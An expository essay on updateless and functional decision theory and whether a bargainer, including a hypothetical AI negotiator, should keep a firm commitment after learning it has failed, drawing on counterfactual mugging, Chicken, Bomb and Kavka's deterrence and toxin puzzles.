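# Updateless decision theory and keeping bargaining commitments after learning they are costly

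## Choosing a policy before learning, and choosing an act after

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice that came out of discussions on LessWrong, an online forum, in 2009. An agent that follows it chooses the complete plan of action with the highest expected value under the beliefs it held before it observed anything. It then carries out that plan, even when later observations show that doing so will hurt it. The theory is relevant to bargaining because a bargainer can gain by deciding in advance to hold out, but may later learn that holding out will fail.

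An AI system is negotiating for a company over how to split the profits of a joint project. Before the talks, it resolved to refuse any share below 60%, because if the other side expects a refusal, it has reason to offer 60% rather than lose the deal. The other side offers half. The AI then learns, beyond reasonable doubt, that the other side will never offer more and that both companies will fail without a deal. Should the AI still refuse, because refusing was part of the plan that looked best before the talks?

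An act is one thing done on one occasion, such as turning down an offer. A policy is a complete rule for what the agent will do after each thing it might observe, such as accepting 60% or more, refusing anything less, and so on for every other turn the talks could take. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a blackmail case in which following the best policy would mean not taking the best act. A researcher who can perfectly predict an AI trading system has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI wires him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is the better act, because $100 million is less than $150 million. But refusing is the better policy, because the researcher never releases the virus against an AI that would refuse,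 and so that AI loses nothing.

An *ex ante* judgement uses the agent's prior, which is its beliefs before it observed anything, while an *ex post* judgement uses its beliefs afterwards. An updateless agent follows the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected value under its prior. An updateful agent revises its beliefs after each observation and takes the act that looks best under the revised beliefs.

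The AI that refuses blackmail is never harmed by its policy, because the researcher never misjudges it. The AI holding out for 60% is in a worse position because it has met a counterpart against whom its policy fails.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of a good policy that sometimes costs the agent money is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, put to LessWrong's readers. Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads. Omega explains all this and asks for the money, and the two will never meet again. (Nesov's own prize was $10,000, and he had the agent pay on tails.)

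Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The $1,000 belonged to a branch of events that did not happen. Had the agent known of the game in advance, Nesov observes, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused Omega. But it hears of the game only once the coin has landed, so the only thing that could make it pay is its own way of deciding.

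The $450 also depends on the prior. Commenters beneath Nesov's post invented a rival called No-mega, which rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, and that No-mega's reward is also $1,000. Paying Omega is then worth $450 × (1 − *p*), and refusing is worth $1,000 × *p*, so paying is better only while *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%. The probabilities are given in Nesov's story, but a bargainer has to estimate how many counterparts will give way to a firm demand. An updateless bargainer whose estimate is wrong enough will keep to a bad policy.

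### What four decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. A CDT agent refuses to pay Omega, since handing over $100 causes only the loss of $100. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that Omega must study the agent at some point to predict it. Before then, a CDT agent will commit to paying because the commitment causes the favourable prediction, but afterwards it declines to commit, even if the coin is still in the air.

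Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it is evidence for, so the agent picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed. Before it sees the coin, an EDT agent will commit to paying, because its willingness to pay is evidence that Omega has predicted payment. Once it has seen heads, it knows that the coin did not land tails, so paying is no longer evidence of a better outcome, and it refuses. Both verdicts assume that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction. An agent that takes this possibility seriously may pay under either theory.

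Updateless decision theory (UDT) originated in Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai treats the agent as an algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The algorithm considers every world it cares about in which something depends on its output, including worlds that its input has ruled out, and returns the output with the best expected result across them all. In counterfactual mugging, the algorithm's output on seeing heads affects both the heads world and the tails world, so it pays.

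This first version chose the output for each input separately, a fault that Dai later fixed. Suppose someone shows the agent how a coin landed and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but will give it nothing if its answer differs from the one it would have given had the coin landed the other way. An agent that picks each answer separately can settle on $10 because it expects that it would have said $10 for the other side of the coin. The fixed version chooses the entire policy at once, so it always takes $20.

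Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, judges an act by what follows if the agent's decision procedure outputs it. Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain the idea with a twin who runs the same algorithm as the agent. The agent controls the twin's output by controlling its own, because the same algorithm produces both. Omega's prediction also depends on that algorithm, so an FDT agent counts the $1,000 on tails among the results of being disposed to pay on heads, and it pays.

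### Two ideas that usually travel together

UDT and FDT agree about Omega, and writers often treat them as one theory. Two separate ideas are at work in them, however, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make clear. Their graphs show how the variables in a decision problem depend on one another, and include the agent's decision rule as a variable alongside the decision itself. Write *D* for the decision, *O* for what the agent has observed, *R* for the decision rule and *U* for utility. The expression *do*(…) means that one sets a variable from outside instead of merely learning its value. Each kind of agent then maximises a different expected utility:

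- EDT: E[*U* | *D*, *O*]
- CDT: E[*U* | *do*(*D*), *O*]
- FDT: E[*U* | *do*(*R*)]

FDT differs from CDT in two respects. It is updateless, because the agent chooses a rule and leaves its observation *O* out of the calculation. It is also functional, because the agent uses a graph in which two runs of one algorithm share a logical cause, even when neither run physically influences the other. An agent can have either feature without the other, which gives six possible theories.

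Two test cases separate them. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem the agent sees two open boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, foresaw that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both do better if both cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues give these verdicts, with the transparent boxes both full:

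| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | takes both boxes | cooperates |
| CDT | takes both boxes | defects |
| Updateful FDT | takes both boxes | cooperates |
| Updateless EDT | takes one box | cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | takes one box | defects |
| FDT | takes one box | cooperates |

The results in the Newcomb column depend only on whether the agent is updateless. A CDT or EDT agent averages $11,000, while one that had committed in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever the other box is full would average $990,010. In the twin case there is nothing to observe, so updating makes no difference, and the result depends on whether the agent treats its twin's choice as tied to its own.

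An AI acts on the updateless idea when it turns down a half share because its original plan required it to. The functional idea matters as well if the counterpart has studied an old copy of the AI. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who works from the agent's original source code, which he obtained before the agent could bind itself. An updateless agent that reasons causally still pays him, since nothing it chooses now can cause the old copy to change. An agent that reasons functionally refuses, and expects the blackmailer to have foreseen this. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the functional account is incomplete, because nobody can yet say how an agent would discover, even in principle, what else would change if its algorithm gave a different output. They suggest that updateless EDT, which avoids this difficulty, is probably an adequate substitute.

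### Keeping to a plan

CDT and EDT agents would both agree to pay Omega if given the chance early enough, but both refuse when the time comes. LessWrong calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent offered the chance to commit early would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make in the moment. People have the same problem with alarm clocks, when an early start seems worth the lost sleep in the evening but not at six in the morning. The sleeper's preferences change with the hour, whereas the agent facing Omega wants money throughout and only its information changes.

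Economists and philosophers distinguish three ways of handling such a conflict. A naive agent makes the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will follow it. For example, it sets the alarm for six and sleeps until eight. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. Collins, in *Sophisticated present bias*, describes this as reasoning backwards, where the agent works out what it will do at the last step, then what is best at the step before given that, and so on to the present. In the alarm example, this agent sets the alarm for eight, or puts the clock on the far side of the room. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and gets up at six.

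A naive agent intends, before Omega's toss, to pay, but then does not. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse, so it expects no prize. It would pay up to $450 for a binding contract offered before Omega made its prediction. A resolute agent pays without a contract. An updateless agent behaves like the resolute one, though philosophers dispute whether resolute choice is rational. Hey and Lotito's *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

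"Consistent" has more than one meaning here. In the discussion under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Sylvester Kollin objected that a sophisticated agent refuses Omega but is still dynamically consistent in the standard academic sense, because it never adopts a plan that it will later abandon. Soto replied that he had meant something stronger, that the agent doesn't need commitments because it already acts as its resolute version would. Sophisticated agents are not consistent in this stronger sense. That doesn't settle whether this is a fault in an agent, and Kollin suspected that Soto's definition simply assumed it is.

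### Updateless agents learn

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, despite what the name suggests. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a two-step procedure. The agent first computes, without looking at any input, which mapping from inputs to outputs has the highest expected utility. It then receives its input and returns the output that the mapping assigns to that input. Its action can therefore depend on what it sees in as much detail as the mapping allows.

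In most situations, choosing a policy in advance leads to the same acts an updateful agent would choose. A policy's expected value is the sum of its payoffs after each possible observation, weighted by the probability of that observation. If each payoff depends only on what the agent does after that observation, and the policy doesn't affect which observations occur, then the best policy picks the best act in each case. Dai gives the example of an agent that must state the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Under the best policy, the agent says 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball is drawn and 3/8 after two, the same answers that ordinary Bayesian learning gives.

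The two kinds of agent behave differently when somebody responds to the policy itself. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads. In the blackmail case, the agent's policy determines whether it ever sees the virus. In a comment on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky wrote that learning, from an updateless standpoint, means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that an updateless agent may well decide in advance to let an action depend on a later discovery, but he saw a trade-off: a policy that responds to more facts fits more situations but also gives other agents more to exploit.

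The AI that demanded 60% could thus have adopted a policy with an exception, such as accepting half from any counterpart that truly cannot offer more. It would then take the deal and still be updateless. The exception is worth including if, by the AI's prior, the benefit of preventing ruinous breakdowns outweighs the loss from counterparts who would respond by making themselves unable to offer more.

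### Chicken

Game theorists model this kind of standoff as the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). A driver who dares while the other swerves gets the best result. Swerving while the other dares is humiliating but survivable. If both dare, they crash, the worst outcome for both. Each driver should therefore dare if the other will swerve and swerve if the other will dare, so neither act is best in every case.

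Bargaining has the same structure whenever a breakdown is worse for both sides than giving way. Daring means insisting on the larger share, and swerving means accepting the smaller one. The crash may be a strike, a war or, in the joint project, the failure of two companies. Each side would insist on its own terms if it were sure that the other would give in.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) use a version in which one driver can predict the other. The predictor moves first, and the second driver sees the move before choosing. The predictor dares if it foresees that the second driver would respond by swerving. A second driver whose policy is to dare whatever happens gets the best possible result, because the predictor foresees that daring would cause a crash and swerves instead. But once the second driver has seen the predictor dare, swerving gives a better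 result than daring.

Standard game theory favours choosing the act after learning. In an example from LessWrong, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now only leave her worse off, so standard theory counts it as irrational. There is an equilibrium in which Alice is known to retaliate and Bob never steals, but the theory excludes it by requiring subgame perfection: a strategy must prescribe a best reply at every point the game could reach, even those it never does. UDT drops this requirement. An updateless Alice retaliates if, by her prior, people rarely steal from someone with her policy, because she then rarely has to carry out the threat. The same reasoning supports a driver who dares against a predictor, but it leads to a crash if the other driver turns out to dare regardless of anyone else's policy.

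## The case for keeping the commitment

An updateless agent judges a bargaining posture by how it would fare against every counterpart the agent might have met, weighted by how likely each meeting was. The counterpart it actually met gets no extra weight. Macé and colleagues illustrate the consequences with payoffs in their game of Chicken. The second driver, Alice, gets 0 if she dares and her counterpart swerves, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and −10 if both dare and they crash.

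Alice doesn't know whether her counterpart is normal or crazy. A normal counterpart predicts her policy perfectly and makes whichever move is best for him, while a crazy one dares whatever her policy is. Alice's prior probability that he is crazy is *p*. She should dare if he swerves, so the only open question is what she should do if he dares.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal counterpart | Against a crazy counterpart | Expected value | Value at *p* = 0.05 |
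|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | he swerves: 0 | they crash: −10 | −10*p* | −0.5 |
| Swerve if he dares | he dares: −1 | he dares: −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice loses 1 if she swerves, whatever *p* is, because even a normal counterpart foresees that she will give way and dares. Always daring is therefore the better policy when *p* is below 1/10. At *p* = 0.05, a thousand drivers who always dare would have about 50 crashes and lose about 500 in total, while a thousand who give way would never crash but would lose 1,000.

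Suppose that Alice's policy is to dare, that *p* is 0.05, and that she sees her counterpart dare. A normal counterpart would have foreseen her response and swerved, so her probability that he is crazy rises from 5% to 100%. If she follows updateless decision theory, she still dares, even though she can no longer deter him and will now lose 10 by daring and only 1 by swerving.

Her counterpart's dare is the only sign Alice has that he is crazy. If she swerves whenever he dares, a normal counterpart who predicts this will dare too. She would like to stand firm against normal counterparts and give way to crazy ones, but she can't do both when a dare is all she has to go on. She has to choose between crashing in 5% of encounters and giving way in all of them.

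An updateful Alice always swerves. Once her counterpart has dared, swerving gets her −1 and daring gets her −10, whichever kind he is. She can't tell which kind he is, because both kinds dare against a driver like her. She loses 1 every time, although 95% of her counterparts would have swerved if she had been a driver who dares back.

Macé and colleagues also count as "crazy" anyone who dares by mistake or because he wrongly expects Alice to swerve. If 5% of counterparts dare no matter what and a tenth of the others wrongly expect a firm driver to swerve, *p* is 14.5% and always daring is worth −1.45, which is worse than giving way. They allow that a driver who dares no matter what may be quite unlikely, and suggest that a more plausible counterpart is one who has already committed himself for his own reasons, such as a view of what is fair.

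### When a firm posture is worth its cost

The calculation for Alice is one case of a general condition. Compare an agent that stands firm with one that gives way under pressure. The two get different results only against counterparts who would press an agent that gives way. Some of these hold back when they face a firm agent, which is then better off by the gain from deterrence. The rest press anyway, and the firm agent has to follow through, which leaves it worse off than if it had given way. Standing firm is the better policy when

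(chance of deterring) × (gain from deterrence) > (chance of having to follow through) × (extra cost of following through).

Under her prior, Alice has a 0.95 chance of deterring her counterpart, which would raise her payoff by 1, from −1 to 0. She has a 0.05 chance of having to follow through, which would lower her payoff by 9, from −1 to −10. Her expected gain, on the left side, is therefore 0.95, and her expected loss, on the right side, is 0.45. The difference of 0.5 is the gap between the two policies' expected payoffs in the table.

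If every counterpart either backs down or has to be fought, the two chances add up to one. Firmness is then worth it while the chance of having to follow through is below *G*/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is the gain and *C* is the extra cost. For Alice this threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 1/10.

But the two chances need not add up to one. Suppose that 60% of counterparts are timid and would swerve even against a driver known to give way, 35% are normal and 5% are crazy. Firmness gains Alice nothing against the timid drivers. The left side of the condition falls to 0.35 while the right side stays at 0.45, so she should now give way, even though a firm driver would crash no more often than before. Firmness helps only when it changes what the other side does, so a bargainer who counts every easy negotiation as a success for toughness will overrate it.

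An updateful agent can accept the same inequality but fills in updated probabilities. After the dare, the chance of deterring this counterpart is 0 and the chance of having to follow through is 1, so the updateful agent gives way. The updateless agent keeps using the probabilities from its prior. Its defenders give several reasons for this, which don't all support the same conclusions.

### The best policy by the agent's own beliefs

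One reason to keep the commitment is that the policy has the highest expected value by the agent's own prior. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses policies has more options. It can adopt the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, which is how an updateful agent acts. An updateful agent cannot follow a policy of always daring, because it will choose to swerve once the counterpart has dared. Judged by the prior, the policy chooser therefore never does worse, and it does better wherever the two differ. Alice can get −1 under either approach, but −0.5 only by choosing a policy.

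Alice must also choose her policy without first taking her observation into account. MacDermott and colleagues prefer the word "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because an agent could select a whole policy and still update on its observation first. If Alice sees the dare, becomes certain that her counterpart is crazy and only then compares complete policies, she expects −10 from always daring and −1 from giving way, so she swerves, just as she would if she were choosing a single act.

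The best plan to make can differ from the best plan to carry out, so the argument needs a further step. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) supply one in *Functional Decision Theory* by arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Other people respond to what the agent will do, regardless of whether a contract or the agent's own reasoning brings it about.

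This step matters most for an agent that never had the chance to commit. MacDermott and colleagues imagine someone who faces the transparent version of Newcomb's problem unprepared. She sees that both boxes are full, realises she would have liked to commit to leaving the $1,000, and leaves it. The predictor has very probably foreseen this reasoning, and she gets the $1 million. Similarly, Alice may learn of the game only when her counterpart is already driving at her. Her policy can influence him before she has thought about it, as long as he could work out how she would reason.

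Philosophers who defend causal decision theory reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that this is no reason to become irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems are unfair in this way, such as one where a predictor rewards anyone who always picks the alphabetically first option and punishes everyone else. They call a problem fair if it rewards or punishes agents for what they will do rather than for how they decide. Chicken is fair by this standard because the normal counterpart cares only whether Alice would dare back, and would respond the same way if she dared out of stubbornness.

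They also ask which decision theory one would want a daughter to follow. They argue that followers of every theory should be glad to hear that she follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants out of life. It would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. In Chicken at *p* = 0.05, a parent would be glad to hear that a daughter always dares. But a parent who then heard that her counterpart had dared would hope that she swerves, and the argument gives no reason why the earlier preference should count for more.

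Ex ante optimality also doesn't guarantee good results. If Alice's prior puts *p* at 0.05 but one counterpart in five is in fact crazy, drivers like her will lose 2 on average when they could have lost 1. The argument establishes only that the policy was the best one given her prior.

### Giving others nothing to exploit

The second reason is that other people change their behaviour once they understand how an agent decides. A normal counterpart knows that an updateful Alice will adapt to whatever he does, so he takes advantage of her by choosing the action that makes her adapt in his favour.

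In the case that Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, the researcher with the virus exploits a causal AI in the same way. If the AI refused to pay the $100 million he demands, both he and the AI would lose at least $150 million. He is very averse to risk, so his scheme depends on predicting that the AI will pay. He has its source code, which shows that it will choose after seeing the virus and take the smaller loss.

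Under the general condition, the case for refusing is strong. Deterring the researcher saves the AI $100 million, while refusing costs $50 million more than paying if he releases the virus anyway. Refusing is therefore the better policy as long as the chance that he releases it regardless is below 100/150, or two in three. In the original story that chance is zero. Alice's limit was one crazy counterpart in ten, because a crash is ten times as bad as giving way. The AI's limit is much higher because paying would cost two-thirds as much as the disaster. If the virus did $1 billion of damage and the demand stayed the same, the AI's limit would also be one in ten.

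Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory, which favours paying this blackmailer, also favours building agents that refuse to pay him. They describe the updateless agent as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really looking at the virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. The same reasoning determines its choice in both cases, so it can't plan to refuse in the prediction and pay in reality.

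An extortionist can also exploit an agent by telling it the truth. In another of their cases, an AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He then writes to ask for $100 million, but only if either the scandal is false and the AI will pay, or the scandal is real and the AI will refuse. The letter explains this rule. An evidential agent that has read the letter pays, because paying would be proof that there is no scandal. But a policy of paying costs $100 million in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal and never prevents one, so an agent that judges policies by its prior refuses.

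Resisting exploitation can conflict with having the best policy, even in simple Chicken. At *p* = 0.2, always daring is worth −2 and giving way is worth −1, so Alice should give way, even though normal counterparts will take advantage of her for it. Always daring would prevent this, but she would crash in a fifth of her encounters and lose more on average than she would by being exploited. Macé and colleagues, who mainly study agents that later conceive of new possibilities, also put ex ante optimality ahead of resisting exploitation when the two conflict.

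### Commitment without a device

A driver who wants others to believe that she won't swerve can throw her steering wheel out of the window. At *p* = 0.05, an updateful Alice who could do this in time and in full view of her counterpart would raise her expected payoff from −1 to −0.5, so a removable wheel is worth up to 0.5 to her. An updateless Alice has the same expected payoff with an ordinary wheel, which is the third reason to be updateless.

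The driver without a steering wheel also crashes into every crazy counterpart she meets. Few people would call her irrational for throwing the wheel away if crazy counterparts are rare enough, and once it is gone she has nothing left to decide. The updateless driver accepts the same crashes in return for the same benefit, and differs only in that she could still swerve.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, calls this advantage costless commitment. He argues that binding oneself usually requires a sacrifice, such as restricting one's options or staking one's livelihood on keeping one's word, and that a CDT agent must make this sacrifice merely to have fewer options. An FDT agent that faces an accurate predictor treats its decision process as if it were as visible as a public promise. It does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do, without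 any extra sacrifice or an earlier chance to commit. Topper compares this to reputation. In ordinary game theory, what a player does now can affect only how others treat it later, but if others can partly read the player's intentions, its plan for this round already affects how they treat it in this round.

The benefit of keeping a commitment depends on how well others can predict whether you will keep it. Topper describes a traveller stranded in the desert, whose death would be as bad as losing $1 million. A passing driver will take her to town if he believes her promise to pay him $1,000 on arrival, and he judges correctly 70% of the time whether she means it. If she is a CDT agent, she won't pay once she is safe, so the driver usually leaves her behind, and her expected result is −$700,000. If she is an FDT agent, she pays, and her expected result is −$300,700. If the driver could detect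 lies no better than chance, she would gain nothing by keeping the promise.

Topper then lets the two kinds of agent compete in a simulated population. One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other player gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of agents that always defect (which is how CDT agents behave in this game), agents that always cooperate, and FDT agents. Before each game, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate if the signal indicates another FDT agent and otherwise defect. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1.

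After each 100 rounds, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. A further 0.1% mutated into a random type. FDT agents eventually took over, even when CDT agents began with a large majority. Without mutations, however, a population that began at about nine to one in favour of CDT stayed at that ratio. FDT agents began to win only when the signal was right about 65% of the time. At 60% or less, they always defected and did no better than CDT agents.

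Topper also ran the transparent Newcomb problem, with $1,000 in one box, a possible $10,000 in the other and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. By his formulas, an FDT agent averages $9,910 a round and a CDT agent $1,100. FDT agents spread so fast that even a population that started with only CDT agents reached the same outcome within 200 generations.

These simulations support keeping promises better than they support carrying out threats. Nobody in them makes a threat, and no counterpart presses on regardless of the agent's policy. The agent who leaves the $1,000 behind can already see the larger prize, and the traveller who pays the driver is already safe in town. Both give up a little after their policy has worked, whereas Alice gives up 9 after hers has failed. Topper also argues that FDT agents save the cost of a commitment device, but his simulations don't test this because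 the agents have no such devices to buy.

Another argument against relying on commitment devices is that some agents would turn down a free one. Suppose the blackmailer works from an old copy of the AI's code, and the AI can now rewrite itself into an agent that refuses blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent would reason that the rewrite can't affect the copy, and that if the virus is coming anyway, remaining able to pay will save $50 million. Depending on what it believes about the copy, it might spend as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Fixing this requires FDT's functional idea as well as the updateless one.

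### Learning that the policy has failed

Yudkowsky describes learning as reacting the way one's past self would have wanted. This account is meant to answer the worry that an Alice who dares against a counterpart she knows to be crazy is ignoring the facts. He accepts that reacting this way may mean passing over the act that is best in the branch of events where the agent has ended up. An updateless mind, he writes, never accepted choosing the best act in that branch as the principle of rational choice.

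After seeing the dare, Alice is certain, as anyone would be, that her counterpart is crazy and that they are about to crash, and she can fasten her seat belt. But her policy already accounted for everything the dare told her. She knew before the game that any dare she saw would come from a crazy counterpart, that she would be unable to deter him, and that she would lose 10 by daring back. Her prior gave this a 5% chance, which accounts for all of the −0.5 at which she valued the policy. If she swerves now because the loss has turned out to be real, she is treating an outcome she had already accepted as a surprise.

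Yudkowsky also denies that an updateless agent has any reason to avoid information, though updateful agents sometimes do. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem, because it knows that seeing the full box would make it behave in a way that leaves the box empty. The same is true in Chicken. If an evidential Alice can't see her counterpart's move, her daring is evidence that he foresaw it and swerved, unless he is crazy. At *p* = 0.05 she therefore dares, for an expected payoff of −0.5. If she can see his move, she will swerve when he dares, so he dares. She would therefore pay up to 0.5 to avoid seeing his move.

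An updateless Alice can look, because looking won't change what she does unless her policy already provides for it. Yudkowsky allows one exception, which is when somebody punishes her specifically for having learned something, even though doing so leaves him worse off. Yudkowsky's account assumes that what the past self wanted is the right standard, which an updateful agent would dispute. The account explains how an agent can know everything Alice knows and still dare without inconsistency, but it gives no separate reason to be such an agent.

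### Which postures the argument covers

This reasoning supports a posture, stubborn or otherwise, only if the agent's prior favoured it over the alternatives. Suppose that Alice's prior put *p* at 0.2, which makes daring worth −2 and giving way worth −1, but she made an arithmetic mistake and resolved always to dare. When she finds the mistake, an updateless Alice swerves if her counterpart dares, because that was the best policy by her prior all along. Her earlier resolution carries no weight, even if she announced it.

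The argument also doesn't support a commitment that could not have influenced anyone. Suppose an AI privately resolves to retaliate against any firm that makes it a low offer, but the firms don't know this, couldn't have predicted it and make everyone the same offer. The chance of deterrence is zero, so the condition fails if retaliating leaves the AI even slightly worse off. How often an AI is in this position depends on how well others can learn or predict its policy.

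Alice dares even against the crazy counterpart in Chicken, who wasn't influenced by her policy either, because by her prior the same policy would have made 95% of the counterparts she might have met swerve. The AI's secret resolve, by contrast, would not have led anyone to make it a better offer. An agent that abandons its commitment whenever its actual counterpart turns out to be unmoved is in effect choosing after each observation again, and those who can predict this will take care to seem unmoved.

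The same test applies to the AI that held out for 60% of the joint profits. If the other side gives way, the AI's company gains 10 points over an even split. If the talks collapse, the company loses the 50 points it could have had. If that were the only loss, the demand would be worth making as long as the chance of collapse was below 10/60, or one in six. But in that story a collapse would also destroy the company. If this is ten times as bad as losing the half share, the limit falls to 10/510, or about 2%. The talks collapse whenever the counterpart won't move, including when it has bound itself to a demand of its own. Unless the AI's prior put the proportion of such counterparts below 2%, holding out was a mistake from the start, and an updateless AI would take the half share.

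## The case for reconsidering once the facts are in

When Alice sees her counterpart dare, her firmness has already failed to deter him. She loses 10 if she dares back and 1 if she swerves. Nothing she does now can affect encounters with drivers who would have swerved, because those encounters did not happen. An updateful agent in her position therefore swerves, even if it agrees that firmness was worth having before the game.

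In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis (1984) considered a country whose threat of nuclear retaliation has failed to prevent an attack. Retaliating would only add useless harm, so it seems wrong, even if the country was right to form the intention to retaliate when doing so might have kept the peace.

Alice accepted the risk of a crash because of what firmness might gain her. Once that gain is out of reach, firmness leaves her with only the loss. Defenders of updatelessness reply that her policy already allowed for the crash, at a probability of 5%, but the loss is just as large when she has foreseen it.

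The philosopher William MacAskill turned this reasoning into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what payoff each act will bring, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. Expected utility theory then has no uncertainty left to handle. Alice knows that her counterpart has dared and knows the payoff of each of her two options, so the principle requires her to swerve.

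### Bomb

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that FDT breaks this principle, using a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to see which box it would choose. She put the bomb in the left box if the simulation chose right, and left that box empty if the simulation chose left. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted the agent would choose right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

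CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns. It chooses left because its algorithm also produced the simulation's choice. If that algorithm outputs "left", the predictor will almost certainly have kept the box empty, and the agent saves $100.

Before the prediction is made, taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Alice's problem has the same structure with less extreme numbers. Her policy fails once in 20 encounters, and following through leaves her 9 worse off than giving way.

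Abram Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that taking the left box is optimal given the probabilities stated in the problem. He argued that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that an agent should be judged by how it does across all the situations this procedure could produce. If a trillion trillion agents who take the left box go through Bomb, on average one burns to death and the rest each save $100. To a defender of FDT, that one death doesn't show that taking the left box was a mistake, just as losing a good bet doesn't show that making it was a mistake.

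This shows that taking the left box is the better policy, which MacAskill can accept, but not that it is the better act for someone who is looking at the bomb. The comparison with betting also fails, because a gambler who has lost cannot take back the stake, whereas the agent in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live.

Another commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the agent's response to a visible bomb didn't affect the prediction, and an updateless agent can take the right box too. The theories disagree only if the predictor simulated the agent looking at the bomb.

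MacAskill thinks the claim that FDT agents get the most utility conflates which way of deciding is best to have with which act is best to perform. He applies this distinction to the argument that parents should want a daughter to follow FDT. Parents who don't know what a long-dead predictor put in the boxes would hope she follows FDT or EDT, but parents who do know would hope she follows CDT. He proposes using causal decision theory to assess acts, characters and rules separately, so someone can have the right disposition and still act wrongly by following it.

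The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that functional decision theory (FDT) replaces the question an agent is facing. She must ask what would happen if FDT recommended a given act, which involves more than her present choice, rather than what would happen if she chose that act. Alice wants to know whether to turn the wheel, but FDT's answer depends on how drivers who reason as she does would fare in general.

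### The deterrence and toxin puzzles

Philosophers were arguing about failed threats long before FDT. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considered a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. The intention would very likely deter the attack, which would do at least roughly as much harm as the retaliation. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliating would kill millions of innocent people.

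Kavka concludes that the nation is right to form the intention but would be wrong to act on it. His explanation is that an intention has what he calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries it out, and here that effect is peace. People usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, which works in ordinary cases because the act is the intention's only important effect.

Kavka's second conclusion is that a rational agent cannot intend to retaliate if it knows it will have conclusive reasons not to, however useful the intention would be. This is more awkward than the first conclusion for an agent that hopes to benefit from threats. A rational agent's intentions depend on what it believes it has reason to do, so pledging to retaliate is only an attempt to form the intention. Kavka's third conclusion is that a good person in this position may be right to corrupt himself,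 for instance through re-education that leaves him willing to retaliate.

Kavka later removed the morality and the war from the problem in his toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay someone $1 million at midnight if she then sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions and pays only for the intention, so if she has it at midnight, she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. Kavka thought that by morning she would have no reason to drink. If she knows this at midnight, she cannot form the intention and does not get the million.

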